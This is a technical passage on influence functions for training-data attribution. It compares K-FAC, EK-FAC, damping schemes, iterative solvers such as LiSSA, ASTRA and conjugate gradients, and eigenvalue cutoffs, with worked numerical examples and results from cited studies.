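In the example above, $A$ and $S$ have about a million entries each. The inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so we only need to invert two matrices with about 1,000 rows each. We compute these inverses once per model and reuse them for every query.

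The eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$ are Kronecker products of one eigenvector of $A$ and one of $S$, and its eigenvalues are the products $\alpha_i\beta_j$ of the corresponding eigenvalues.

*Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) notes that the independence assumption is exact for deep linear networks. With squared error, $\delta$ in such a network is a fixed matrix times the sampled output error, and neither depends on the input. In a nonlinear network, the input determines which units are active, so it affects both $a$ and $\delta$.

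### EK-FAC re-estimates the eigenvalues

K-FAC can assign curvature to weights that never receive a gradient. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with $a=(1,0)$ and $\delta=(1,0)$ for 80% of examples, and $a=(0,1)$ and $\delta=(0,1)$ for the other 20%. The weight from the first input to the second output and the weight from the second input to the first output never receive a gradient. K-FAC still assigns them curvature because $A$ and $S$ depend only on how often each input and each output gradient occurs, not on which ones occur together.

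George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) proposed EK-FAC as a correction in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue $\alpha_i\beta_j$ with the average squared component of the gradient along the corresponding eigenvector. This recovers the true eigenvalues in the example.

But the eigenvectors can be wrong too. Suppose instead that half the examples have $a=\delta=(2,1)$ and the other half have $a=\delta=(2,-1)$. K-FAC and EK-FAC now give the same matrix, and both miss the true one:

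| Examples | Eigenvalues of $G_\ell$ | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ | 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2 |
| $(2,1)$ or $(2,-1)$ | 17, 8, 0, 0 | 16, 4, 4, 1 | 16, 4, 4, 1 |

In the second row, the true eigenvectors combine several weights, while each K-FAC eigenvector involves only one. $G_\ell$ is exactly flat in two directions, but the approximation has no flat directions because its smallest eigenvalue is 1.

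George and colleagues proved that, for the given eigenvectors, EK-FAC's eigenvalues minimize the sum of squared errors over all entries of the matrix. EK-FAC is therefore never further from $G$ than K-FAC by this measure. They add that this doesn't guarantee a more accurate product of the inverse with a gradient. Overestimating an eigenvalue by 0.01 adds the same squared error whether the true value is 10 or 0.001, but it reduces the weight $1/\sigma$ by about 0.1% in the first case and by a factor of 11 in the second.

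Transformers apply the same weights at every token of a sequence, so the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over tokens. The average square of this sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens if the terms are independent with mean zero, and with the square of that number if they are identical. For the 512-token sequences in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. Some directions are probably closer to the first case and others to the second.

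Grosse and colleagues handle this by computing $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, then re-estimating the eigenvalues from the complete summed gradients. This gives the correct average squared gradient component along each eigenvector, though the eigenvectors themselves may be wrong. They apply the method only to the transformer's feedforward layers and hold the attention weights fixed. For their largest model, they also split $A$ and $S$ into two diagonal blocks each to save memory. In a test on a model with 810 million parameters, this kind of splitting slightly lowered agreement with the full EK-FAC scores.

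### Where λ enters a factored matrix

Damping an EK-FAC matrix is straightforward, since its eigenvalues are stored one by one. Adding $\lambda$ to each of them gives exactly the approximate matrix plus $\lambda I$. K-FAC can do the same once it has the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. But if one wants to avoid computing eigenvectors, adding $\lambda I$ is awkward, because $A\otimes S+\lambda I$ is not a Kronecker product and its inverse no longer splits into two small ones. Martens and Grosse therefore damped the two factors separately. Expanding the product shows that this is a different operation:

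$$(A+aI)\otimes(S+bI)=A\otimes S+b\,(A\otimes I)+a\,(I\otimes S)+ab\,I ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are now positive numbers. With $ab=\lambda$, the first and last terms are the ordinary damped matrix. The two middle terms add $b\alpha_i+a\beta_j$ to the eigenvalue $\alpha_i\beta_j+\lambda$. Since the arithmetic mean of two positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, this addition is never less than $2\sqrt{\lambda\alpha_i\beta_j}$. Writing $\sigma$ for $\alpha_i\beta_j$, the damped curvature is therefore at least $(\sqrt\sigma+\sqrt\lambda)^2$, compared with $\sigma+\lambda$ for ordinary damping. At $\sigma=\lambda$ it is at least twice as large.

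Martens and Grosse set $a=\pi\sqrt\lambda$ and $b=\sqrt\lambda/\pi$. Here $\pi$ is not a probability but the square root of the average eigenvalue of $A$ divided by that of $S$. Suppose that $A$ has eigenvalues 10 and 0.01, $S$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, and $\lambda=0.01$. Then $a\approx0.316$ and $b\approx0.032$:

| Eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$ | Undamped | With $\lambda$ added | With damped factors |
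|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 10 | 10.01 | 10.64 |
| 10 and 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.337 |
| 0.01 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.337 |
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01001 | 0.0106 |

The steepest directions get about the same weight under both methods, and so do the flattest. Damping the factors gives about 17 times less weight to directions that are steep in one factor and flat in the other. No single $\lambda$ added to the combined eigenvalues could reproduce this column, so the two methods can rank training examples differently at every setting. A reported $\lambda$ for K-FAC means little unless the paper also states whether it was added to the factors or to the combined eigenvalues.

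Martens and Grosse found that damping the factors often works better than adding $\lambda$ to the combined matrix, for reasons they call "somewhat mysterious". But they found this in optimization, where they also rescaled each step using the exact Fisher matrix and adjusted the factored damping separately during training. An influence calculation has neither correction, so the advantage may not carry over.

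For EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues tie the damping strength to the eigenvalues themselves. In each layer $\ell$, they set

$$\lambda_\ell=0.1\times\mathrm{mean}(\Lambda_\ell),$$

where $\Lambda_\ell$ contains the layer's re-estimated eigenvalues. If the loss is multiplied by a constant, $\lambda_\ell$ changes by the same factor, so it no longer matters for the ranking whether the loss is a sum or an average. A layer whose eigenvalues are ten times smaller also gets ten times less damping.

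Damping by a tenth of the mean eigenvalue can suppress most directions, because a few large eigenvalues can determine the mean. If 1% of a layer's eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are $10^{-5}$, the mean is about 0.01 and $\lambda_\ell$ is about 0.001. This is a hundred times the curvature in 99% of the directions, so damping removes about 99% of the undamped term in each of them.

### What each approximation costs

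Going from $H$ to K-FAC takes four steps: replacing $H$ with $G$, dropping the blocks between layers, using EK-FAC's eigenvectors, and replacing its eigenvalues with K-FAC's products. Hong and colleagues measured how much each step degrades the influence estimates, using networks small enough to compute with the exact Hessian. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 images from Digits, a dataset of 8-by-8-pixel handwritten numerals. They chose hyperbolic tangent activations so that $R$ isn't zero within layers.

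To measure LDS, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 models with different seeds on each, or 5,000 models for every combination of network and training length. With that many seeds, retraining noise should distort the comparison much less than in studies that average over five seeds.

They also measured the error of each approximation $\hat H$ directly. They multiplied each training gradient $v$ by $\hat H^{-1}$ and then by the exact $H$, and recorded how far the result was from $v$:

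$$\text{error}=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\|H\hat H^{-1}v_i-v_i\|^2}{\|v_i\|^2}.$$

Lower error generally went with higher LDS. Attribution quality was best with $H$ and fell step by step with $G$, block-diagonal $G$, EK-FAC and K-FAC, though the gap between $H$ and $G$ was sometimes small. The table gives each step's share of the total increase in error and of the total loss in LDS, in percent, for a network of depth 8 and width 16:

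| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ to $G$ | 3.5 | 71.6 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| $G$ to block-diagonal $G$ | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 26.3 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Block-diagonal $G$ to EK-FAC | 29.6 | −2.3 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

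The negative entry is an exception to the general order: at 10 epochs, EK-FAC did slightly better than the block-diagonal $G$ it approximates.

The paper's table caption describes the LDS figures as percentages of the total change from $H$ to K-FAC, but the text describes the first one as a drop of 71.6 percentage points. The figures add up to 100 in every setting, so the caption must be right, and the figures don't show how far LDS fell. Hong and colleagues report that the methods' scores are close together late in training, so the 5.2% at 1,000 epochs is a small share of a total drop in LDS that was itself small.

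At 10 epochs, replacing $H$ with $G$ accounts for 3.5% of the error but 72% of the lost LDS, partly because of how the error is measured. If the approximation has the right eigenvectors but gives a direction the eigenvalue $\hat\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$, that direction contributes to the error in proportion to $(\sigma/\hat\sigma-1)^2$. An eigenvalue that is five times too small therefore contributes 25 times as much as one that is five times too large (16 versus 0.64), so a few underestimates by K-FAC can make up most of the error. The measure also uses only training gradients, whereas an influence score depends on the query's gradient too.

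The size of $R$ relative to $H$ fell sharply during training and then levelled off, as one would expect from the formula for $R$. It was larger in deeper networks, but the share of the lost LDS due to replacing $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix didn't rise steadily with depth. At 100 epochs, that share was 12% with one layer, 40% with four and 19% with eight.

With one layer and 100 epochs, the share of the error due to replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix rose from 1.3% at width 32 to 9.2% at width 128. Over the same range of widths, the replacement's share of the lost LDS rose from 12% to 19%, then fell to 14%. The theory for very wide networks predicts that $R$ eventually becomes negligible, but these widths are probably far too small to test it.

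K-FAC's eigenvalues were the largest source of error in six of the eight distinct settings. The paper's abstract attributes most of the error and most of the loss in influence quality to these eigenvalues. The tables support the claim about error in many settings, but they don't support the claim about influence quality, because moving from EK-FAC to K-FAC never accounts for more than 46% of the lost LDS.

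Results differ in other studies on how much this last step matters. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* found that EK-FAC gave better results than K-FAC in every configuration it compared, although it didn't measure the accuracy of the approximations directly. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from the eigenvalue correction in small language models and used plain K-FAC. The lack of clear improvement is surprising because correlated tokens in transformers are an additional source of error in K-FAC's eigenvalues.

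Researchers agree more widely that EK-FAC can be improved. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver for the damped $G$, and the more accurate inverse matrix-vector products significantly improved attribution.

### Is R noise or curvature?

Many practitioners want to discard $R$. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls $G$ a natural substitute for $H$ because it omits the indefinite residual term. This view is reasonable because the derivation of the influence formula breaks down where the curvature is negative, and all negative curvature comes from $R$. The measurements by Alain and colleagues also did not support weighting negative directions by $1/\sigma$.

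Hong and colleagues point out that $R$ can contribute positive as well as negative curvature, so discarding it can remove useful information. Their result at 10 epochs supports this, and it is more striking because they didn't correct the Hessian's negative eigenvalues. They inverted every matrix by dropping eigenvalues with an absolute value below 0.0001 and added no damping, so the remaining negative eigenvalues of $H$ kept their sign. If $R$ were mostly noise, inverting $H$ this way should have given worse results than inverting $G$.

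However, some of the lost LDS may come from the cutoff dropping flat directions, rather than from ignoring their exact curvature. If $G$ has a curvature of 0.00005 in some direction and $R$ adds 0.001, the cutoff keeps that direction for $H$, with a weight of about 950, but removes it for $G$. With damping instead of a cutoff, $G$ would have kept it with a weight close to $1/\lambda$.

Damping would also bring the inverses of the two matrices closer together. At $\lambda=0.1$, a curvature of 0.005 or −0.005 from $R$ changes the weight of an otherwise flat direction from 10 to 9.5 or 10.5. Hong and colleagues reasonably avoided damping because it would have obscured the differences between the approximations they were comparing, but most users of $G$ do add it. They didn't vary the cutoff either, and they list both as open questions. The 72% comes from a deep network trained for only 10 epochs,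 and their LDS estimates were most uncertain for deep networks and short training.

For a network trained close to convergence, the choice between the two views makes little practical difference, because $R$ is small and replacing $H$ with $G$ loses little accuracy. The choice matters more for models that stop early or can't fit their data, including large language models. The 10-epoch result suggests that the replacement could reduce accuracy for language models too, but it doesn't directly estimate by how much, because a small classifier early in training makes systematic errors, while much of a language model's remaining error comes from unpredictable text and largely cancels in $R$. Comparing $H+\lambda I$ with $G+\lambda I$ on the same retrained models, over a range of $\lambda$, would show how much of the advantage of $H$ early in training remains after damping.

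## Iterative solvers and eigenvalue cutoffs as regularization

After choosing a curvature matrix and a damping strength $\lambda$, we must multiply a gradient by the inverse of the damped matrix. This is easy with K-FAC and EK-FAC. For $H$ or $G$ themselves, some methods approximate the product iteratively and stop after a limited number of steps, while others compute a few hundred eigenvalues and ignore the rest. Both shortcuts change the weight of each eigenvector, so $\lambda$ accounts for only part of the regularization in the final score.

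### LiSSA stops before it reaches the flat directions

Koh and Liang proposed LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) as an alternative to conjugate gradients. In its simplest form, it starts from $x_0=0$ and repeats

$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\frac1s\Big(g_q-(H+\lambda I)\,x_{t-1}\Big),$$

where the scale $s$ is a positive number. The bracket measures how far $x_{t-1}$ is from solving $(H+\lambda I)x=g_q$, and each step adds a fraction $1/s$ of it. In practice, each step estimates the product with $H$ from a small random batch, but suppose for now that the product is exact.

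Let $c=\sigma+\lambda$ be the damped curvature along an eigenvector, and let $b$ be the query gradient's component along it. Each step multiplies the current component of $x$ by $1-c/s$ and adds $b/s$. After $T$ steps, the geometric series gives

$$\frac bs\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\Big(1-\frac cs\Big)^j=\frac{1-(1-c/s)^T}{c}\;b .$$

The exact inverse would give $b/c$. The two agree as $T$ grows only if $c$ lies between 0 and $2s$. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states the underlying series for invertible matrices whose eigenvalues are all below 1. As written, this condition is too weak, because a negative eigenvalue satisfies it but makes the series diverge.

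The table gives the weights for $s=5$ and $T=1{,}000$. Its last column replaces early stopping by an extra damping of $s/T=0.005$.

| Damped curvature $c$ | Exact weight $1/c$ | LiSSA weight | $1/(c+s/T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 86 | 67 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 181 | 167 |
| 0 | none | 200 | 200 |
| −0.001 | −1,000 | 221 | 250 |
| −0.01 | −100 | 637 | −200 |

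At $c=0.001$, LiSSA reaches 18% of the exact weight and would need about 23,000 steps to reach 99%. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* derives the same approximation, an implicit damping of $s/T$ added to $\lambda$. For positive $c$ well below $s$, the true LiSSA weight is at most about 30% above the approximate weight.

In a direction with $\sigma=0$, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 should raise the weight from 1,000 to 10,000, but with these settings it rises only from 181 to 198. An experiment that varies $\lambda$ at a fixed number of steps could make the scores look much less sensitive to damping than they are.

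Slightly negative curvature is even harder to notice. At $c=-0.001$ the recursion diverges, but in 1,000 steps the power $(1-c/s)^T$ grows only to 1.22. The resulting weight is 221, similar to that of a flat direction. It is also positive, as it would be under gradient descent, whereas the exact inverse gives −1,000, so stopping early happens to correct the sign. How well this works depends on $T$, since the weight grows to about 6,400 after 10,000 steps. At $c=-0.1$ the weight reaches 4 billion within 1,000 steps, so the divergence is obvious.

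Checking self-influence doesn't help here, because the LiSSA weight is positive for every $c$ below $2s$, including negative values. With exact products, then, no example can get a negative self-influence.

### Setting LiSSA from the spectrum

Users of LiSSA have mostly chosen the scale, the number of steps and the batch size by trial and error. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, derive all three from the largest eigenvalue $\sigma_{\max}$ and the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. They treat LiSSA as stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic $\frac12x^\top(G+\lambda I)x-g_q^\top x$ and recommend

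$$s=\sigma_{\max}+\lambda,\qquad T\approx\frac{2s}{\lambda},\qquad \text{batch size}\ \ge\ \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(G)}{\sigma_{\max}} .$$

The batch size matters because a single batch can have much more curvature than the average. Suppose that one example in a hundred has a curvature of 100 in some direction and the others have none, so that the average is 1. With $s=2$, no damping and one example per step, each step has a 1% chance of multiplying the error in that direction by −49 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average error halves at every step, but the average *squared* error grows 25-fold. Klochkov and Liu prove that in logistic regression, individual runs can fail to converge even when the average over many runs converges.

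A larger batch reduces the noise. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) gives pseudo-code for another method, which periodically computes the Hessian-vector product on the full dataset and uses it to correct the single-example products in between. This method's average step is the same as LiSSA's, so stopping early has the same effect on flat directions.

Klochkov and Liu estimated the trace and the largest eigenvalue from products of $G$ with random vectors. They recommend the settings below for $\lambda=5$. The last column shows $\lambda$ divided by the average eigenvalue they measured.

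| Model | $\sigma_{\max}$ | Steps | Batch size | $\lambda$ / average eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 270 | 150 | 100 images | 3,800 |
| ResNet-50 | 470 | 200 | 5 images | 6,100 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 780 | 500 | 30 tokens | 540,000 |
| Llama-1, 7 billion | 1,600 | 1,000 | 50 tokens | 880,000 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5,600 | 2,000 | 200 tokens | 61,000 |

The batch size for ResNet-50 is probably a misprint, since the reported trace and eigenvalue give about 87. For language models, one ordinary sequence has more than enough tokens.

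These settings give the flattest directions 86% to 92% of the weight $1/\lambda$. The stated $\lambda$ therefore accounts for nearly all the regularization, but only because it is so large. The number of steps needed grows like $1/\lambda$, so at $\lambda=0.01$ Llama-1 would need about 320,000 steps per query. Klochkov and Liu chose $\lambda=5$ for demonstration and say LiSSA is feasible for large models if the damping is large enough. In effect, the computing budget then determines $\lambda$.

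A $\lambda$ of 5 removes most of the inverse's effect. The trace of the curvature matrix for Llama-1 is about 40,000, so at most 8,000 of its 7 billion directions can have a curvature above 5. In all other directions the weight is between $1/10$ and $1/5$, so the score is close to a dot product of gradients with a few thousand steep directions down-weighted.

Even this much correction can matter. Klochkov and Liu used OPT to compare ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each. Unrelated sentences looked less similar under the damped inverse than under plain gradient similarity, so the paraphrases stood out more. The test involved no retraining. Its reported step size of 0.003 also exceeds $2/785\approx0.0025$, the limit above which the recursion should diverge according to their eigenvalue estimate, so either the step size or the estimate must be wrong.

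Klochkov and Liu also compared LiSSA scores for 25 ImageNet training images with the results of fine-tuning on an objective that Bae and colleagues designed to match the damped score. The two agreed for some images and were both close to zero for others. For the rest, both were large but disagreed, which Klochkov and Liu attribute to fine-tuning moving the model too far for a quadratic approximation to hold.

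### When more steps stop helping

The method in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* produces the same recursion by actually training the network. For each training example, it takes $T$ gradient steps with the example upweighted and $T$ with it downweighted, then stores both parameter changes. To score a query, it evaluates the model at the two sets of parameters and compares the outputs. With step size $\eta$ and $H_\lambda=H+\lambda I$, the part of the damped score that $T$ steps leave out is

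$$g_q^\top\,(I-\eta H_\lambda)^{T}\,H_\lambda^{-1}\,g_m ,$$

where the superscript $T$ is a power. Setting $\eta=1/s$ gives LiSSA's filter again.

On a network with 110,000 parameters trained on MNIST, LDS and the correlation with leave-one-out retraining both rose sharply over the first 200 steps and then levelled off. A step size of 0.03 gave the steadiest improvement. The paper attributes the plateau to the error term becoming small, but the error is small only in directions with enough damped curvature. At $\eta=0.03$, 200 steps amount to an extra damping of 0.17, and a direction with $c=0.001$ has reached only 0.6% of its exact weight. Unless $\lambda$ is large, LDS can evidently stop improving long before the inverse is accurate.

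With the largest step size, accuracy fell slightly at very large $T$. The paper suggests that the parameters had left the region where the linear approximation holds, or that the iteration had become unstable. Curvature that remained slightly negative after damping would also cause a similar decline at large $T$.

### ASTRA makes convergence independent of flatness

Plain iteration is slow in flat directions because one scale $s$ has to suit the steepest direction too. The ASTRA algorithm, introduced in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, rescales each step with the EK-FAC matrix $\hat G$:

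$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\alpha\,(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\Big(g_q-(G+\lambda I)\,x_{t-1}\Big).$$

If the iteration starts from zero with $\alpha=1$, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct it using products with the real $G$, which don't depend on EK-FAC's assumptions.

To see why this helps, suppose that $\hat G$ has the right eigenvectors but gives some direction the eigenvalue $\hat\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$. Each step then multiplies the remaining error in that direction by $1-\alpha(\sigma+\lambda)/(\hat\sigma+\lambda)$. If EK-FAC's damped eigenvalue is twice the true damped eigenvalue, 200 steps at $\alpha=0.01$ remove 63% of the error, regardless of the direction's curvature. If it is ten times too large, the same 200 steps remove only 18%.

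The ASTRA experiments compared this with the plain iteration at the same $\lambda$. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, with $\alpha=0.01$ in all four settings. For the plain iteration, the best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1, and LDS was very sensitive to that choice. These step sizes imply the following extra damping after 200 steps:

| Dataset | Stated $\lambda$ | Best step size | Extra damping after 200 steps |
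|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0052 | 1 | 0.005 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.0052 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| UCI Concrete | 0.0017 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

On CIFAR-10, the hidden damping is about 36 times the stated damping. These figures assume that the solver starts at zero. Public implementations start from the query gradient, which lowers the CIFAR-10 figure to about 0.33 and hardly changes the others.

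ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all of the paper's settings, which include small regression networks, image classifiers and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Its LDS was about 0.5 in many of them, and averaging scores over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where, with averaging, ASTRA reached 0.6 and EK-FAC reached 0.25.

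Since both methods used the same $\lambda$, the gain comes from a more accurate inverse. Not all of it comes from flat directions, because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers, which make up most of ResNet-9. The earlier result that LDS rose as the solver progressed in low-curvature directions is better evidence about early stopping. If the hidden damping had been useful regularization, LDS should have fallen.

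### Conjugate gradients

Conjugate gradients also minimizes the quadratic $\frac12x^\top Mx-g_q^\top x$, with $M=H+\lambda I$, but it chooses a new search direction $d$ and step length at every iteration. The step length is

$$\frac{r^\top r}{d^\top Md},\qquad r=g_q-Mx .$$

When $d^\top Md$ is positive, this step leads to the lowest point of the quadratic along $d$. When it is zero, the quadratic is a straight line along $d$ with no lowest point, and the formula divides by zero. When it is negative, the step has the wrong sign and leads to the highest point along $d$.

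The earlier example had curvatures 1 and −0.01 and a query gradient of $(1,\,0.1)$. Without damping, the first search direction is the gradient. Its curvature is positive, $d^\top Md=0.9999$, so the first step does not reveal a problem, and the estimate becomes $(1.01,\,0.10)$. The second search direction has negative curvature, and the step along it has length about −99. This changes the estimate to $(1,\,-10)$, which is exactly $H^{-1}g_q$, including the wrong-signed weight on the negative-curvature direction. Damping of $\lambda=0.01$ makes the second curvature zero, so the second step divides by zero.

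A solver can check the sign of $d^\top Md$ and return the current estimate as soon as that value isn't positive. In the example, the returned estimate is a multiple of the query gradient, so the ranking is by dot products. But a positive value doesn't prove that $M$ is positive definite, as the first step shows, and a run of a few iterations can end before the solver detects negative curvature.

The directions that early stopping keeps depend on the query. After $k$ iterations, the estimate is a combination of $g_q,Mg_q,\dots,M^{k-1}g_q$, with coefficients that depend on $g_q$. The solver tends to first resolve directions where the curvature is high and the gradient has a large component. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 0.001 and the solver stops after one iteration. Both directions then get a weight of 1.01 for the query gradient $(1,\,0.1)$, but 92 for $(0.1,\,1)$. No single extra $\lambda$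 reproduces this effect. LiSSA, by contrast, applies the same filter to every query.

Conjugate gradients needs far fewer iterations than LiSSA when the matrix-vector products are exact. But its formulas assume the same matrix at every iteration, and the ASTRA paper notes that it performs poorly when each product comes from a different random batch. This is a serious limitation for large training sets.

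### Cutoffs and low-rank methods

We can also drop the terms with small eigenvalues instead of shrinking them. A pseudo-inverse with threshold $\tau$ gives a direction with eigenvalue $\sigma$ the weight $1/\sigma$ if $|\sigma|\ge\tau$ and zero otherwise. Hong and colleagues inverted their matrices this way. The table compares a cutoff, damping, and undamped LiSSA with $s=5$ and $T=250$, so $s/T=0.02$.

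| Curvature $\sigma$ | Damping, $\lambda=0.02$ | LiSSA, 250 steps | Cutoff, $\tau=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 33 | 39 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 48 | 49 | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| −0.001 | 53 | 51 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 100 | 65 | −100 |

Damping and early stopping still give flat directions more weight than steep ones. A cutoff gives no weight to flat directions below its threshold and the most weight to directions just above it. For example, an estimated eigenvalue of 0.0051 gets a weight of 196, but one of 0.0049 gets zero. With damping, the weights would be 39.8 and 40.2.

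The cutoff also leaves negative eigenvalues that are large in magnitude unchanged, including their sign, and a small $\tau$ does not protect against them. In the earlier example where the flat direction has curvature −0.01, training example B scores −0.8 with this cutoff, 0.2 when only positive eigenvalues are kept, and 1.2 with damping of $\lambda=0.02$. The choice of method therefore determines whether B counts as harmful.

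Low-rank methods keep a fixed number of eigenvalues. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia et al., 2021) uses Arnoldi iteration, a relative of the Lanczos method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $H$, about 200 times, and builds an orthonormal basis from the results. Restricting $H$ to that basis gives a small matrix whose leading eigenvalues approximate the eigenvalues of $H$ with the largest absolute values. The method keeps perhaps 10 to 100 of them, projects every gradient onto their eigenvectors and divides by the eigenvalues. The Arnoldi iteration runs only once per model, so scoring is thousands of times faster than with LiSSA. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) builds on the same construction, with a 200-dimensional subspace.

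Selecting eigenvalues by absolute value keeps both the most negative and the most positive ones. When Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on CIFAR-10, it ended at a saddle point, where negative eigenvalues made up 7% of the total magnitude of the top 100. For that model they kept only the positive eigenvalues, which gives the negative directions zero weight.

The cutoff keeps the directions that the inverse would weight least. Schioppa and colleagues justify this partly by showing that dropping the others changes the quadratic approximation by at most half the largest dropped eigenvalue times the squared length of the parameter change. This bound can still be large, because the parameter change can be very long in a flat direction. In example B, with curvatures 1 and 0.001, the flat direction contributes $5/n^2$ to the fall in the quadratic at its minimum, and the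 steep one only $0.02/n^2$. Their other argument is stronger. Noise in the estimated Hessian adds variance in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, so the smallest eigenvalues give the least reliable terms. Keeping the largest eigenvalues of $H^{-1}$ instead worked less well in their experiments.

In their experiments, they corrupted some training labels or translations, then tried to find the corrupted examples by ranking the training data by self-influence. On a network with 3,000 parameters, Arnoldi with enough eigenvalues beat the exact Hessian, which they attributed to the near-zero eigenvalues in the exact inverse. A damped inverse would have been a fairer comparison.

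Results on larger models were mixed. The table gives average precision, which is 100 when every corrupted example ranks above every clean one. Random projection approximates a plain dot product of gradients.

| Task | Arnoldi | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 800,000 parameters, 100 dimensions | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| German–English translation, 20 dimensions | 54.4 | 28.0 |

On the MNIST task, LiSSA scored 95.0 after ten steps, too few to correct for curvature except in the directions where it is highest. Finding corrupted labels in MNIST therefore seems to require little information about curvature, so success on this task is weak evidence that flat directions can be ignored.

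## What a damped influence score estimates

Damping and early stopping both reduce the weight of flat directions in an influence score. Whether this makes the score less accurate depends on what it is meant to estimate. If the target is the undamped score $g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m$, then $\lambda$ serves only to keep the computation numerically stable and should be as small as stability allows. But $\lambda$ may instead describe how the model was trained, or how far it may change. In that case $\lambda$ is part of the target's definition, and each value defines a different target.

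Bae and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as part of the definition of what an influence score estimates. They divided the difference between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into several parts and varied $\lambda$ on a network trained on a tenth of MNIST. A larger $\lambda$ reduced the errors from the solver and the linear approximation, but increased the part that comes from the damping penalty. They call this part a "gap" rather than an error because it is the difference between the answers to two different questions. They also define an objective, the proximal Bregman response function, that penalizes changes to the network's training outputs and to its weights. The damped Gauss-Newton score is the exact first-order response of a linearized version of this objective to reweighting a training example.

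This explains what the formula computes, but not which $\lambda$ to use or why. Researchers have interpreted $\lambda$ as a limit on parameter movement, as a stand-in for limited training time, or as how strongly a probability distribution is held near the trained parameters.

### A limit on parameter movement

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* considers a user who has a trained model and its training data but not the training procedure, as is common with downloaded models. This user can't measure how much an example contributed during training, so the paper instead uses the finished model's sensitivity to the example, which the user can measure by training the model further with and without it. The damped score approximates the difference between the two results. The penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$ keeps the parameters within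 a trust region, a neighbourhood where the quadratic approximation of the loss is reasonably accurate.

However, fixing $\lambda$ doesn't fix the size of this neighbourhood. In the earlier example, the curvatures are 1 and 0.001, and the gradients are $(1,\,0)$ for A and $(0.2,\,0.1)$ for B. At $\lambda=0.01$, removing A moves the parameters by $0.99/n$ and removing B moves them by $9.1/n$. To limit both movements to $1/n$, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.1 for B but could be zero for A.

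The right $\lambda$ also depends on the number of training examples. Suppose the quadratic approximation is accurate up to a distance of 0.01. With 1,000 examples, the undamped formula moves the parameters by 0.1 when B is removed, and setting $\lambda=0.009$ reduces this to 0.01. With a million examples and the same curvatures, the undamped movement is only 0.0001, so no damping is needed. The trust region is therefore a weak reason for damping when a user removes one example from a large training set and the model has converged, but a better reason when the user removes a large group.

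It is also a better reason for a model that hasn't converged, because further training then moves the parameters even if the data stay the same. With damping, the predicted movement on the full data is $\hat\Delta=-(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla J$, which doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. The paper shows that the effect of upweighting example $m$ on the parameters is then

$$-(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(g_m+H_m\hat\Delta\big),$$

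where $H_m$ is the Hessian of that example's loss. The expression in the second pair of brackets is approximately the example's gradient after the further training. The usual damped score leaves out $H_m\hat\Delta$, so it uses the gradient from before.

With the penalty, $\lambda$ must still be well above the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. A strict limit on distance would remove this requirement, because any quadratic has a minimum within a ball. But if the curvature is negative in some direction, that minimum lies on the edge of the ball even when no example's weight has changed. The minimum would therefore mainly reflect where further training would move the parameters, and changing an example's weight would shift it only slightly.

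### How well damped scores predict further training

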